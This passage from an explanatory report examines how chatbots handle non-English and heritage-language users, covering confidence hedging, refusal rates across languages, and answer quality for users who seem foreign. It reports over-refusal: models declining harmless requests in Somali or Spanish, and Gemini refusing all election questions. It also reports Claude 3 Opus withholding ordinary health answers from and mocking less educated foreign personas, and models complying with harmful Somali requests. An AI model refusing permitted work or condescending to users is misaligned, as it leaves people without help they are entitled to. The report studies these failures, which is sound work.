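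The Llama 3.1 8B results look much worse, with up to 77% of the model's strongly worded answers wrong in German, compared with 38% in English. But the model got only 23% of all German questions right in this test, which is below chance. Zhou and colleagues measured 44% for it on German exam questions. The translation or the prompt format probably caused part of the failure, so GPT-4o's figures are the better guide.

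Each exam question has one correct answer, so this test can't detect false certainty about rules that depend on a person's circumstances, as in the voting audit.

### When bilingual readers rely on an answer

Rathi and colleagues then studied how people respond to such wording. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English and rated their proficiency as advanced. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Under each question, they saw only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look the answer up later.

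This design reflects the situation of heritage-language users better than the prompt-only studies do, because it compares the same person in two languages. But the participants may not have grown up with either language at home, and people with advanced skills in both don't represent someone who understands Spanish well but reads it slowly.

The researchers calculated what they call overreliance risk by multiplying the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong.

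| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

A reader would act on about seven wrong answers out of every 100 strongly worded ones in English, and about twelve in Japanese. GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong more often in French than in Japanese, but people relied on the French ones less.

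The frequent hedges in Japanese did not fully protect its readers. Japanese bilinguals relied more on replies in Japanese than on replies in English at every level of certainty, even when the replies were hedged. This may be because hedges don't always signal doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models put doubt into words, draws on linguistic research showing that people also hedge to be polite, especially toward someone of higher status. Readers who are used to polite hedges may learn to ignore them, but the paper does not test this in Japanese readers, so the explanation remains a guess.

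German bilinguals, by contrast, relied less on strong wording in German than in English. French readers treated expressions of confidence about the same in both languages.

The risk figures are rough estimates. They combine people's choices on geography questions with a model's errors on an exam, and participants saw no answers, so they could not reject one for looking implausible. The English reliance rate is an average over all three groups, so the table partly compares different people. The figures also leave out how often a model uses strong wording, a serious omission for Japanese, where the model mostly hedges. The team left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak expressions in it, and so did not measure whether Chinese speakers discount the strong wording they see so often.

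Answers that don't state any level of confidence may be the bigger problem. Earlier research cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on them even more than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely hedge unless asked to, so ordinary users mostly see these answers. For example, an answer in Vietnamese that simply gives Friday as the deadline for online voter registration shows the voter no sign of uncertainty.

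### What a hedge means to native speakers

To compare a hedge with a model's accuracy, researchers need to know what probability the hedge suggests to readers. Terranova and colleagues measured this in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They had GPT-5 mini write answers at several levels of certainty and selected 80 per language. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. A range is more realistic than a single number because "probably" might suggest anything from 55% to 80%.

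Averaged over all 80 answers, the range was 39% to 61% in English, 34% to 60% in Japanese, 39% to 68% in Hindi and 47% to 69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain answers higher probabilities than English speakers did, while Japanese speakers gave the most certain answers lower probabilities.

The Japanese result may be consistent with the reliance experiment, in which people relied more on confident wording in Japanese, despite the apparent conflict. Judging how sure a speaker sounds is different from deciding whether to act on what they say, so a Japanese reader may hear less certainty in a phrase and still find it good enough to act on.

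These differences may come partly from the phrases rather than the readers, because GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases for each language. With only seven to ten raters per language, a few individuals could also affect the result. The researchers excluded raters who gave very certain wording a minimum below 40% or very uncertain wording a maximum above 60%. This rule removes careless raters, but also anyone who interprets such phrases differently. It excluded three of the ten Hindi raters, so the real differences between languages might be larger than the published ones.

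### Probabilities, repeated answers, hedges or percentages

Terranova and colleagues went on to compare four ways of measuring confidence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The methods are listed here from best calibrated to worst:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Read the probability the model gives to its chosen letter |
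| Repeated answers | Ask ten times and count how often the most common answer appears |
| Hedges | Ask for a phrase such as "possibly", and convert it to a probability using the native speakers' ratings |
| Percentages | Ask the model to state its confidence as a number |

Percentages were the least reliable of the four measures of confidence, even though they look more precise than words like "probably". Models often gave round figures such as 75%, and sometimes gave the best of four options less than 25%, which is lower than the chance that a blind guess is right. A chatbot's reply to "How sure are you, in percent?" therefore deserves little trust.

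Models were best calibrated in English on average, and significantly better calibrated than in every other language except French. Higher accuracy in English explains part of this gap, but differences between the languages remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. So models make more mistakes in Hindi or Chinese, and their confidence also matches their accuracy less well than the additional mistakes would predict.

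The ranking changed when the models had to write an answer without seeing options, as people usually ask chatbots to do. In a smaller test with five models, hedges had a lower ECE (0.49) than the probabilities of the answer's words (0.54). But neither was much help in judging which answers to trust. Only about a quarter of the answers were correct, and AUROC was barely above chance, at 0.56 for hedges and 0.55 for probabilities. The models had no more than 12 billion parameters and the questions were hard without options, so larger chatbots probably do better.

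### Stated confidence in Spanish

Neither wording study includes Spanish, so the nearest evidence comes from a numerical scale. Zhou and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate its confidence in its own written answers from 1 to 9. The ECE of these ratings was 26.9% in English and 31.0% in Spanish on trivia questions, and 12.8% in English and 16.3% in Spanish on math problems. ECE was therefore about four points higher in Spanish on both tasks, while accuracy was about nine points lower. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and rating confidence on a scale is different from writing "creo que" ("I think") in a sentence.

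Results from related languages are a poor substitute for results from Spanish readers. Italian and French are both close to Spanish, but Italian speakers read weak hedges as considerably more confident than French speakers did, and Spanish readers could resemble either group or neither. Someone who grew up in the United States and went to school in English may also read a Spanish hedge by English conventions, while her mother reads it by the conventions of Mexico or Colombia. If so, the same hedge could lead one to check the answer and the other to act on it.

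## Do models refuse too often or too rarely outside English?

Models can refuse too often or too rarely outside English, depending on the request and, to a large extent, on the model. Four small open models refused nearly all harmful requests in English but far fewer in Somali, mostly because they couldn't write a coherent Somali reply of any kind. Recent models each refuse borderline requests more often in some languages than in others, but which languages those are varies by model.

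All the tests below change the language of the text a model receives, and none involves heritage speakers. (Refusals triggered by a user's apparent background are a matter for "Do users who seem foreign get worse answers in English?")

### Three reasons to decline

If the Vietnamese-speaking voter asks for help sending her neighbors a false election date, a good model refuses. If she asks how to register late and the model can state the rule correctly, refusing is an over-refusal. If she asks whether the county office will open on Saturday and the model has no current information, it should respond that it doesn't have the answer, which researchers call abstention, and tell her who would.

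| Request | What a good model does | The opposite failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Declines | Under-refusal |
| Harmless, and the model knows the answer | Answers | Over-refusal |
| Harmless, but the model doesn't know | Says so and points to a source | A made-up answer |

A single refusal rate mixes all three. If it falls, the model may have become more helpful, more dangerous or more willing to guess.

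An extreme case comes from Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, who tested the multilingual model Aya 23 8B in Somali. It refused 5 of 100 harmful requests and 17 of 50 harmless ones. Its overall refusal rate was about 15%, which sounds moderate, but it refused harmless requests nearly seven times as often as harmful ones. (The ratio is rough, because a language model labeled most of the replies to harmful requests and Dahir labeled the others by hand.)

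### Harmless requests that look harmful

A volunteer who runs a Spanish-language community page might ask a chatbot to rewrite an abusive post politely, which is a harmless request even though the post is offensive. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on this task in English and five of them in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean as well. It counted a reply as a false refusal if the model declined or added unrequested moral advice.

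In English, false refusals ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection of posts. Most rates in the other languages were lower. Spanish had the highest of the five, with more than 40% for Gemma 2 9B, which was higher than any of the nine models' rates in English. Chinese had the lowest, with 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. All five models in the multilingual test date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date for current chatbots.

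The Spanish result may also largely reflect the posts used rather than the language. The posts came from a different collection in each language, and in English the models were more likely to refuse posts that were more toxic or that attacked people's nationality, religion or politics. If the Spanish collection had more such posts, its refusal rate would be higher in any language. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of language from that of the collections.

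One of their experiments does hold the content roughly fixed. When they translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them and translated the results back, false refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. Language therefore probably made a difference, although the translation may have softened some of the insults. The researchers suspect that models refuse so little in Chinese because they often fail to detect abusive text. A model with that weakness would also comply with some Chinese requests that it should refuse.

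In English, attacks on a nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refused posts as in the full collections. This matters to diaspora communities in particular, because people who moderate an immigrant group's page probably see many such posts.

### Why MORBench makes English look worst

The MORBench comparison is also dated, since it includes models as old as Llama 2, from 2023. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark, which has 8,400 harmless prompts that sound harmful, 1,200 in each of seven languages. Llama 2 refused between 33% and 61% of the English prompts, depending on model size, but at most 16% of those in Chinese, Italian, French or Japanese.

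This is weaker evidence than it looks that Llama 2 was most overcautious in English, because the prompts were not parallel across languages. A language model wrote them separately in each language, and the team then picked those whose internal representations were most similar to those of prompts that models commonly refuse. The refusal rates before and after this selection suggest that it worked much better in English.

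| Model | English, before selection | Spanish, before selection | English, selected | Spanish, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 6% | 4% | 33% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 2% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Before the team picked out the hardest prompts, Llama 2 13B refused almost as often in Spanish as in English. The large gap appeared only after that selection, so much of it may reflect how hard the English prompts were. The other three models had small gaps or none. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 14B refused 17% of the selected prompts, about twice its English rate.

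Pan and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused most often in English, which made up about 90% of its training data, and more often in Japanese than in Italian. They suggest that models are more cautious in languages where they have had less safety training. That could explain the difference between Japanese and Italian, but it doesn't fit the English result very well.

### Recent models differ from one another

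*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison for recent models. It tested 24 models from American and Chinese developers with parallel requests in eight languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Most of the requests asked for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, for instance at work or in government, without mentioning any illegal means. A control set didn't involve shifting power but touched on other topics that models tend to refuse. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model should help with some of these requests, so a refusal isn't always an error. But if a model helps in English and refuses the same request in Spanish, at least one of those decisions is hard to defend.

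Averaged over the models, refusal rates in the eight languages were within five percentage points of each other for every type of request. Spanish never differed significantly from the average. Only Swahili and German did, and only for requests that would give the user power at nobody's expense. Models rarely refused such requests, but they did so more often in Swahili and less often in German.

Individual models varied much more across languages than the average did. The researchers divided each model's odds of refusal in its most-refused language by its odds in its least-refused language. This ratio was 1.5 to 2 times as large as chance would produce, depending on the type of request. A model that refused one type of request more in a given language also tended to refuse the other types more in that language. But the order of the languages in one model had almost no relation to the order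 in another, so the differences largely canceled out in the average.

Bilingual users therefore can't depend on asking again in English to avoid a refusal. It may help with one chatbot and make a refusal more likely with another, so an average across models is of little use to someone who uses only one.

The study is limited because only AI systems checked the translations and the models answered with their reasoning switched off. In a preliminary test of eight models, reasoning lowered refusals overall, but Martorell and colleagues have not yet measured whether it also makes refusal rates more equal across languages.

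### Harmful requests in Somali

Dahir's main experiment paired 100 harmful requests in English with Somali translations. A version of Claude labeled each reply as a refusal, compliance or unclear. The "unclear" label covered incoherent text, replies in the wrong language and off-topic replies.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in English | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
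|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 in English to 97 in Somali. Compliance with harmful requests rose only from 21 replies to 30, and the remaining 273 Somali replies were unclear. Dahir judged nine of the 30 compliant replies to be coherent passages written mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma, the model that was best at Somali. Aya complied less often in Somali than in English.

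This suggests that the models' poor Somali is, for now, preventing some harmful replies that safety training should prevent. If developers improve a model's Somali without checking its refusals, harmful help could become more common. Gemma's results give some grounds for optimism, since 60 of its 70 intelligible replies were refusals, but only 7 of Llama's 19 were.

Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of the harmless Somali requests, Aya and Llama to 2% each, and Qwen to none. Llama refused none of these requests, so it had a perfect over-refusal rate even though it almost never gave a helpful answer.

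Dahir translated the requests, labeled the harmless set alone and checked a sample of the other labels, so no second Somali speaker has confirmed the results. The models ran with an English instruction to be harmless, and three of the four were compressed, which may have hurt their Somali more than their English. The English requests also came from well-known safety tests that may have been in the models' training data. None of this is likely to explain gaps of 40 to 93 points, but it makes their exact size uncertain. The models are small and date from 2024, and large commercial chatbots probably write much better Somali.

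Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, reproduce 2024 results showing a similar problem in GPT-4, a commercial model, which gave more harmful and more irrelevant output in languages with little training data.

### What a developer's own figures can hide

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports refusals in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It does not report them for Spanish, Vietnamese, Tagalog or Somali. The main results pool all seven languages.

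| Claude Fable 5.1 | Without a system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Harmful requests handled without giving harmful help | 94.67% | 99.53% |

The pooled refusal rate of zero means that the model refused no harmless test request in any of the seven languages. The other pooled figures, like the averaged exam scores, could hide a bad result in one language. If each language had the same number of requests, the 5.33% of harmful requests that the model handled badly could reflect a 37% failure rate in Hindi and no failures in the other six. Nothing suggests that the errors are so concentrated, but the pooled figures can't rule it out.

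Anthropic also ran these tests without the safeguards it adds to its products. It says its cybersecurity filters still block some harmless uses, so people may get more refusals than the table shows.

Peppin and colleagues at the AI company Cohere recommend that developers report which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each. Reporting refusal rates by language would take little extra work, since a developer that has tested refusals in seven languages already has the numbers.

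### When chatbots decline to discuss elections

Refusals of civic questions can also come from a company's policy. In March 2024, for *Are Chatbots Misinforming Us About the European Elections?* (2024), the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International asked four chatbots ten questions about the European Parliament elections in each of ten languages. Google's Gemini answered most questions in nine languages but consistently refused in Spanish. The questions in each language concerned a different country, so the cause may have been a setting for Spain rather than the language itself.

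Democracy Reporting International repeated the test in May 2024 with five questions about voting procedures, for a total of 50 per chatbot (*When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, 2024).

| Chatbot, May 2024 | Refused | Wrong or partly wrong | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50 of 50 | 0 | – |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 20 of 50 | 11 | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 1 of 50 | 14 | 29% |
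| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 12 | 24% |

Copilot refused every question in English and Portuguese but only some in other languages, with no visible pattern. Of the three chatbots that answered anything, it made the fewest errors, but only because it answered fewer questions. Its answers were wrong at least as often as the others', although the numbers are too small to rank the chatbots with confidence. These chatbots are long out of date, and the tests are mainly useful as a warning that a restriction can apply in one language but not another.

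Democracy Reporting International praised Gemini's blanket refusal, arguing that giving voters no information is better than giving them partly wrong information. In its first report, the group argued that refusals don't harm elections because they only make voters look elsewhere. The outdated answer in the late-registration example gives this view some support.

But the argument depends on whether users can find good information elsewhere. Most people in the European tests would be asking in an official language of their own country, so the election authority's website was probably in that language. A Somali speaker in Ohio may find no official election page in Somali. Gemini referred users to an ordinary Google search, which helps little when reliable pages in their language are scarce.

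A rough calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let $p$ be the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong, $s$ the chance that a voter who gets no answer never finds the rule, and $k$ the harm of a wrong answer relative to having no information. If voters don't check the answers they get, refusing does less harm when

$$s < k \times p$$

In the 2026 voting audit, 18% of Spanish answers were outdated or wrong. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as leaving a voter uninformed, refusing is better only when fewer than 36% of the refused voters stay uninformed. Counting incomplete answers as partly harmful would raise that threshold. The share who stay uninformed is probably well below it among bilingual voters who can read the county's English page, but may be above it among recent immigrants with no official page in their language. A blanket refusal in Spanish is hard to justify for the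 best models, because GPT-5.5 answered most of the audit's Spanish questions completely and accurately.

### Do models admit ignorance equally in every language?

A chatbot that declined to answer only when it was likely to be wrong would avoid much of this trade-off. Research on whether models can do this across languages is recent, and *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) dates the first study of multilingual abstention to 2024.

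A good test of abstention includes both questions the model should answer and questions it should not. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) does this with solvable and unsolvable math problems in English, French and Greek. With an ordinary prompt, most of the models rarely abstained. Two Qwen3 models abstained about 25% of the time, and they did so more accurately in Greek than in English, abstaining on more of the unsolvable problems and fewer of the solvable ones.

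When the prompt included a warning that a problem might have no solution, all the models abstained much more often. Gemma 4 31B and the Qwen3 models then identified unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they also abstained on more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on almost no Greek, was clearly better at abstaining in English.

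Adapting a model to a language didn't fix this, because it made the model abstain more in that language on both solvable and unsolvable problems. A developer who counted only the unsolvable problems would see an improvement, but users would also get more needless refusals.

How often a model abstains also changes between versions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. In a language where a model knows less, a larger share of the additional answers would probably be wrong.

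These studies didn't test whether chatbots admit ignorance about American rules as often in Spanish as in English. The "I have no comment" replies in Spanish on TruthfulQA don't settle the question, since the models were apparently copying a sample answer. The math results are only a loose guide, because a model can work out that a problem has no solution from the problem itself. To recognize that it doesn't know a county's registration deadline, it has to judge the limits of its own knowledge.

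## Do users who seem foreign get worse answers in English?

Some models have given worse English answers to users who seemed foreign, but the effect depends heavily on the model and on how the prompt reveals the user's background. In the best-known test, Claude 3 Opus answered about 96% of science questions correctly without any information about the user, and 69% when a short biography described the user as a poorly educated Iranian. GPT-4's score barely changed. Irrelevant personal details mostly affect newer models less, though none of the follow-up studies below repeats the original test on a current model. Non-native phrasing, dialect and mixed languages usually lower scores by a few points in writing, and may lower them far more in speech.

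These findings matter to immigrants who switch to English hoping for a better answer, and to US-raised speakers who ask in English on a parent's behalf. Most of the studies vary what a model can infer about the user. Two used text from people whose background the researchers knew, but neither recruited heritage speakers as a group.

### Biographies in front of exam questions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA and on 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. All the questions were multiple choice and in English. The researchers put a short first-person biography before each question and also asked it without one as a control.

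The main experiment used four fictional users. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston, and Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, and Alexei, from a Russian village, both have little schooling and fix old cars. Patel and Alexei write halting English. On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower than the control for the non-native speakers and for the less educated users. Scores dropped most for Alexei, who belongs to both groups. On SciQ, Claude and Llama also did worse for non-native speakers, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

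Another experiment separates the traits better by using pairs of biographies that differ in education but have the same country and hobbies, and very similar wording.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Llama 3 8B, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 78.2% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 77.4% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
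| American, less educated | 91.7% | 74.1% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 66.2% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's scores fell far more when the user was both Iranian and less educated than when only one of these was true. Low education lowered its SciQ score by 2.4 points for the American user and 25.5 points for the Iranian user. Being Iranian made no real difference for the highly educated user.

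Llama's results don't show a bias against foreigners, even though they look just as bad at first. Its SciQ score fell by 21 points with the biography of the highly educated American, almost as far as with that of the less educated Iranian. Any biography seems to have lowered this small model's score on SciQ, but on TruthfulQA it scored higher with each of these four biographies than with none.

In a separate comparison of American, Iranian and Chinese users, country of origin mattered little for GPT-4 and Llama. Neither model showed a meaningful difference between countries when the users were highly educated. When they were less educated, GPT-4's accuracy on SciQ fell by about the same amount for all three nationalities, to 93–94%. Claude's scores for less educated users varied more, at about 92% for Americans, 84% for Chinese and 80% for Iranians. But Claude scored higher on TruthfulQA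 for highly educated Chinese users than for the control.

### Refusals and mock accents

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. It refused 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.8% from highly educated foreigners, so here too the rate rose noticeably only when users were both foreign and less educated. GPT-4 and Llama refused questions from less educated foreign users no more often than questions without a biography.

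A refusal lowers these accuracy scores as much as a wrong answer does. Across the five less educated foreign biographies with published scores, Claude's accuracy was on average about 11 points below the control, while its refusal rate for such users was about seven points higher. If the two averages cover similar biographies, more than half of the loss came from extra refusals rather than wrong answers.

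The refusals covered ordinary health and history as well as sensitive subjects. Claude withheld answers about anatomy, women's health, nuclear power, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks from less educated Iranian or Russian users, though it answered the same questions for others. When a user from a Russian village asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told him the question had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and folk music. An immigrant who asks about her own health could be refused in the same way.

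Some replies were openly mocking. Claude opened one with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English", then said that it knew little about investing and that people in its village didn't worry about such things. The researchers found condescending, patronizing or mocking language 43.7% of the time for less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. According to MIT News' *Study*, a 2026 article on the research, that is a share of refusals, not of all answers. At that rate, about five in every hundred questions from less educated foreigners would have drawn a refusal with such language. Claude also mocked users while answering correctly, as when it told Alexei, in an imitation of Russian-accented English, that the right answer was a bar graph.

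Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training text may reflect the common prejudice that non-native speakers are less intelligent. People who rated a model's answers during training may also have rewarded it for withholding information when a user seemed likely to misunderstand. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either of them.

### What four invented people can show

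The biographies are caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge. A language model wrote most of them, but those for highly educated users in the country comparison came from real doctoral students' web pages. Alexei's biography combines his origin, schooling, broken English and fishing, so we can't tell which of these Claude reacted to.

Alexei is also only one invented person. Thousands of answers give a precise estimate of how Claude treats him, but another less educated Russian, with other hobbies and better grammar, might have got quite different results. Claude scored 80% on SciQ with one set of less educated Iranians and 69% with another, which suggests that the wording matters a good deal.

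Few people tell a chatbot their life story before asking it a question. The researchers respond that chatbots increasingly collect such information themselves. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, stores facts about a user and uses them to tailor replies in later conversations. This makes the concern reasonable, but stored facts would look different from the experiment's biographies. A memory might record, in neutral English, that someone lives in Houston, works nights and translates for her mother. The experiment didn't test any memory feature.

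All the questions were in English, so the results can't show whether a biography would matter more or less in Spanish or Russian.

### Has the effect persisted in newer models?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, when the models it tested were already about two years old. The closest later test, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), put one-sentence descriptions of a user before factual questions. The descriptions varied in occupation, expertise, reading level and credulity, but not systematically in origin or English proficiency. The table compares questions without a description to questions with a randomly chosen one, such as a biology question preceded by a description of an aspiring shipbroker.

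| Model | Trivia, no description | Trivia, unrelated description | Medical research, no description | Medical research, unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6% | 60.0% | 40.2% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1% | 88.3% | 49.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 45.1% | 41.8% |

The oldest model lost 28 points on trivia, while the three newer ones lost less than one. On medical research questions, the newer models still lost 3 to 9 points.

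Much of the problem was again that the model withheld answers. Of 2,000 cases studied in which the description changed whether the answer was right, 868 had the model claiming not to know something, often after it had answered the same question correctly without the description. In one case, it declined to tell a Colombian swimmer who invented the hovercraft, saying the question didn't relate to his background. So a model can fail a foreign user simply because the question doesn't match the biography. This may partly explain Claude 3 Opus's results, but it can't fully explain them, because the model did almost as well for the highly educated American as with no biography.

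Users described as having a low reading level are the closest match to the earlier study's less educated users. On medical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 31% for these users and 41% for advanced readers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference was about one point on those questions but five points on graduate-level science. Claude 3 Sonnet also lectured credulous users in a patronizing tone, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much less.

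Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be an objective question-answering assistant also cut its relative change on one set of short factual questions from 22% to 0.3%. All the figures in the table come from tests that used this instruction, so a chatbot without it might do worse.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested a stated nationality by asking two open models to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender for a user who called himself White, Black or Singaporean. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often for the Black user than for the White user, but 1.8 points less often for the Singaporean user. Almost all of these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Qwen3-VL 8B had none. When the researchers removed the stated identity and wrote the request in African American or Singaporean English, Gemma generally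 complied more often and softened its answers less. Part of that change probably came from removing the stated identity, because plain English requests without one also led to fewer failures.

Class may affect answers more than origin does. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) gave four models profiles of Indian and American students and found that all four wrote more complex explanations for high-income students. Race and caste made no significant difference in most conditions. Simpler explanations aren't necessarily less accurate, but the pattern resembles GPT-4's earlier results, in which schooling mattered and nationality hardly did.

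The severe effect seen in Claude 3 Opus has therefore probably shrunk in newer models. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from other traits and from models released in 2025 or earlier.

### Earlier conversations as a clue to identity

Real conversations give a more natural test of what stored information might do. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people of known background had held with chatbots. They placed each conversation before new questions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom or whether the user qualifies for a US government benefit. The new questions were always worded the same way, and the right answer never depended on who was asking.

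Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B both gave different answers to different groups of users. In some subject areas, at least half of the answers changed for certain groups defined by age, religion, region of birth or region of residence. Both tended to advise Black, Asian and Hispanic users to see a doctor more often than White users with the same symptoms.

These shifts may be small in practice. With thousands of conversations, even a slight change in the probability of "yes" is statistically significant, and the largest difference in recommended salaries was just over $400. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where answers change most easily. The study measures whether answers are consistent, not whether they are right, so it doesn't show which group got better answers. Some people may also have stated their background outright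 in the earlier conversation.

*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalized models sometimes give answers that fit a user's history instead of the facts. Suppose the Vietnamese-speaking voter heard from a relative that registration had closed, and told her chatbot so. A model with this weakness might later repeat her belief to her as fact. This could happen to anyone, but it is worse for people with few other sources to check.

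### English as a second language

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to native and non-native English speakers without telling the models which group a writer belonged to. The 124 participants wrote more than 12,000 prompts in their own words. On tasks with a definite right answer, GPT-4o scored 94% for native writers and 93% for non-native writers. For each of the other four models, also from 2024 or earlier, the two groups' scores differed by a point or less.

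The gap grew much larger when the researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet to respond as if to a native or non-native speaker. They used the correct label in one round and a false one in another, so the effect of the label can be separated from the effect of the writing.

| Claude 3 Sonnet | No label | Labeled native | Labeled non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts by native speakers | 87% | 88% | 63% |
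| Prompts by non-native speakers | 87% | 87% | 63% |

Telling Sonnet that the user was a non-native speaker lowered its score by about 25 points, regardless of who had written the prompt. The writing itself hardly lowered the score. Sonnet sometimes replied to labeled prompts in Spanish, French or Indonesian, and the scoring accepted only answers that followed the task's instructions, so some answers marked wrong may have been right but in a language the user hadn't asked for. The label did not affect GPT-4o.

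Most of the writers rated their English as advanced, so the result is weak evidence about people with limited English proficiency. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) covered a wider range of proficiency by having a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at four skill levels. The translations varied in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. The prompts asked for help with writing, such as drafting a message or summarizing an argument, so the study doesn't measure factual accuracy.

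Across 34 open models, each one-level improvement in a skill raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest level to the highest in one skill would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points, while a model ten times as large scored about 0.2 points higher. Models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but they tended to match a prompt's weak organization or thin vocabulary. Someone who uses a chatbot to make up for limited English may therefore get back a letter with correct spelling and grammar that is still poorly organized.

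Content and mechanics had the strongest effects. The content effect is hard to interpret as a penalty for bad English, because the lowest content level called for vague or off-topic ideas, and a vague request gives any reader less information. A language model graded the replies, and its ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings.

### Dialect

US-raised speakers may write a native but nonstandard variety of English, such as Chicano English, which developed in Mexican American communities. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program to rewrite exam questions in the grammar of several dialects, leaving the answer options in standard English. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models tested.

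| Test | Standard English | Chicano English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches) | 87.7% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SciQ | 97.7% | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| MMLU | 71.5% | 65.4% | 68.8% |

The six-point drop for Chicano English on MMLU is misleading because the two scores cover different questions. The standard score covers 11,672 questions, but the Chicano English score covers only the 6,772 that the program changed. Of the MMLU questions that GPT-4o mini got right in standard English, it still got 95.2% right in Chicano English. Since it got 65.4% of the 6,772 questions right in Chicano English, its standard-English accuracy on them was at most 65.4% / 0.952, or 68.7%. The dialect therefore lowered its accuracy by at most about 3.3 points. The Indian English version covers nearly all the questions, so its 2.7-point drop is a fairer estimate.

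A few constructions, such as leaving out "is" or writing "y'all", caused much of the drop in performance in the dialects where they are common. Rule-based rewriting may understate the problem, since earlier research found larger drops with African American English written by people.

### Spanglish, Taglish and other mixtures

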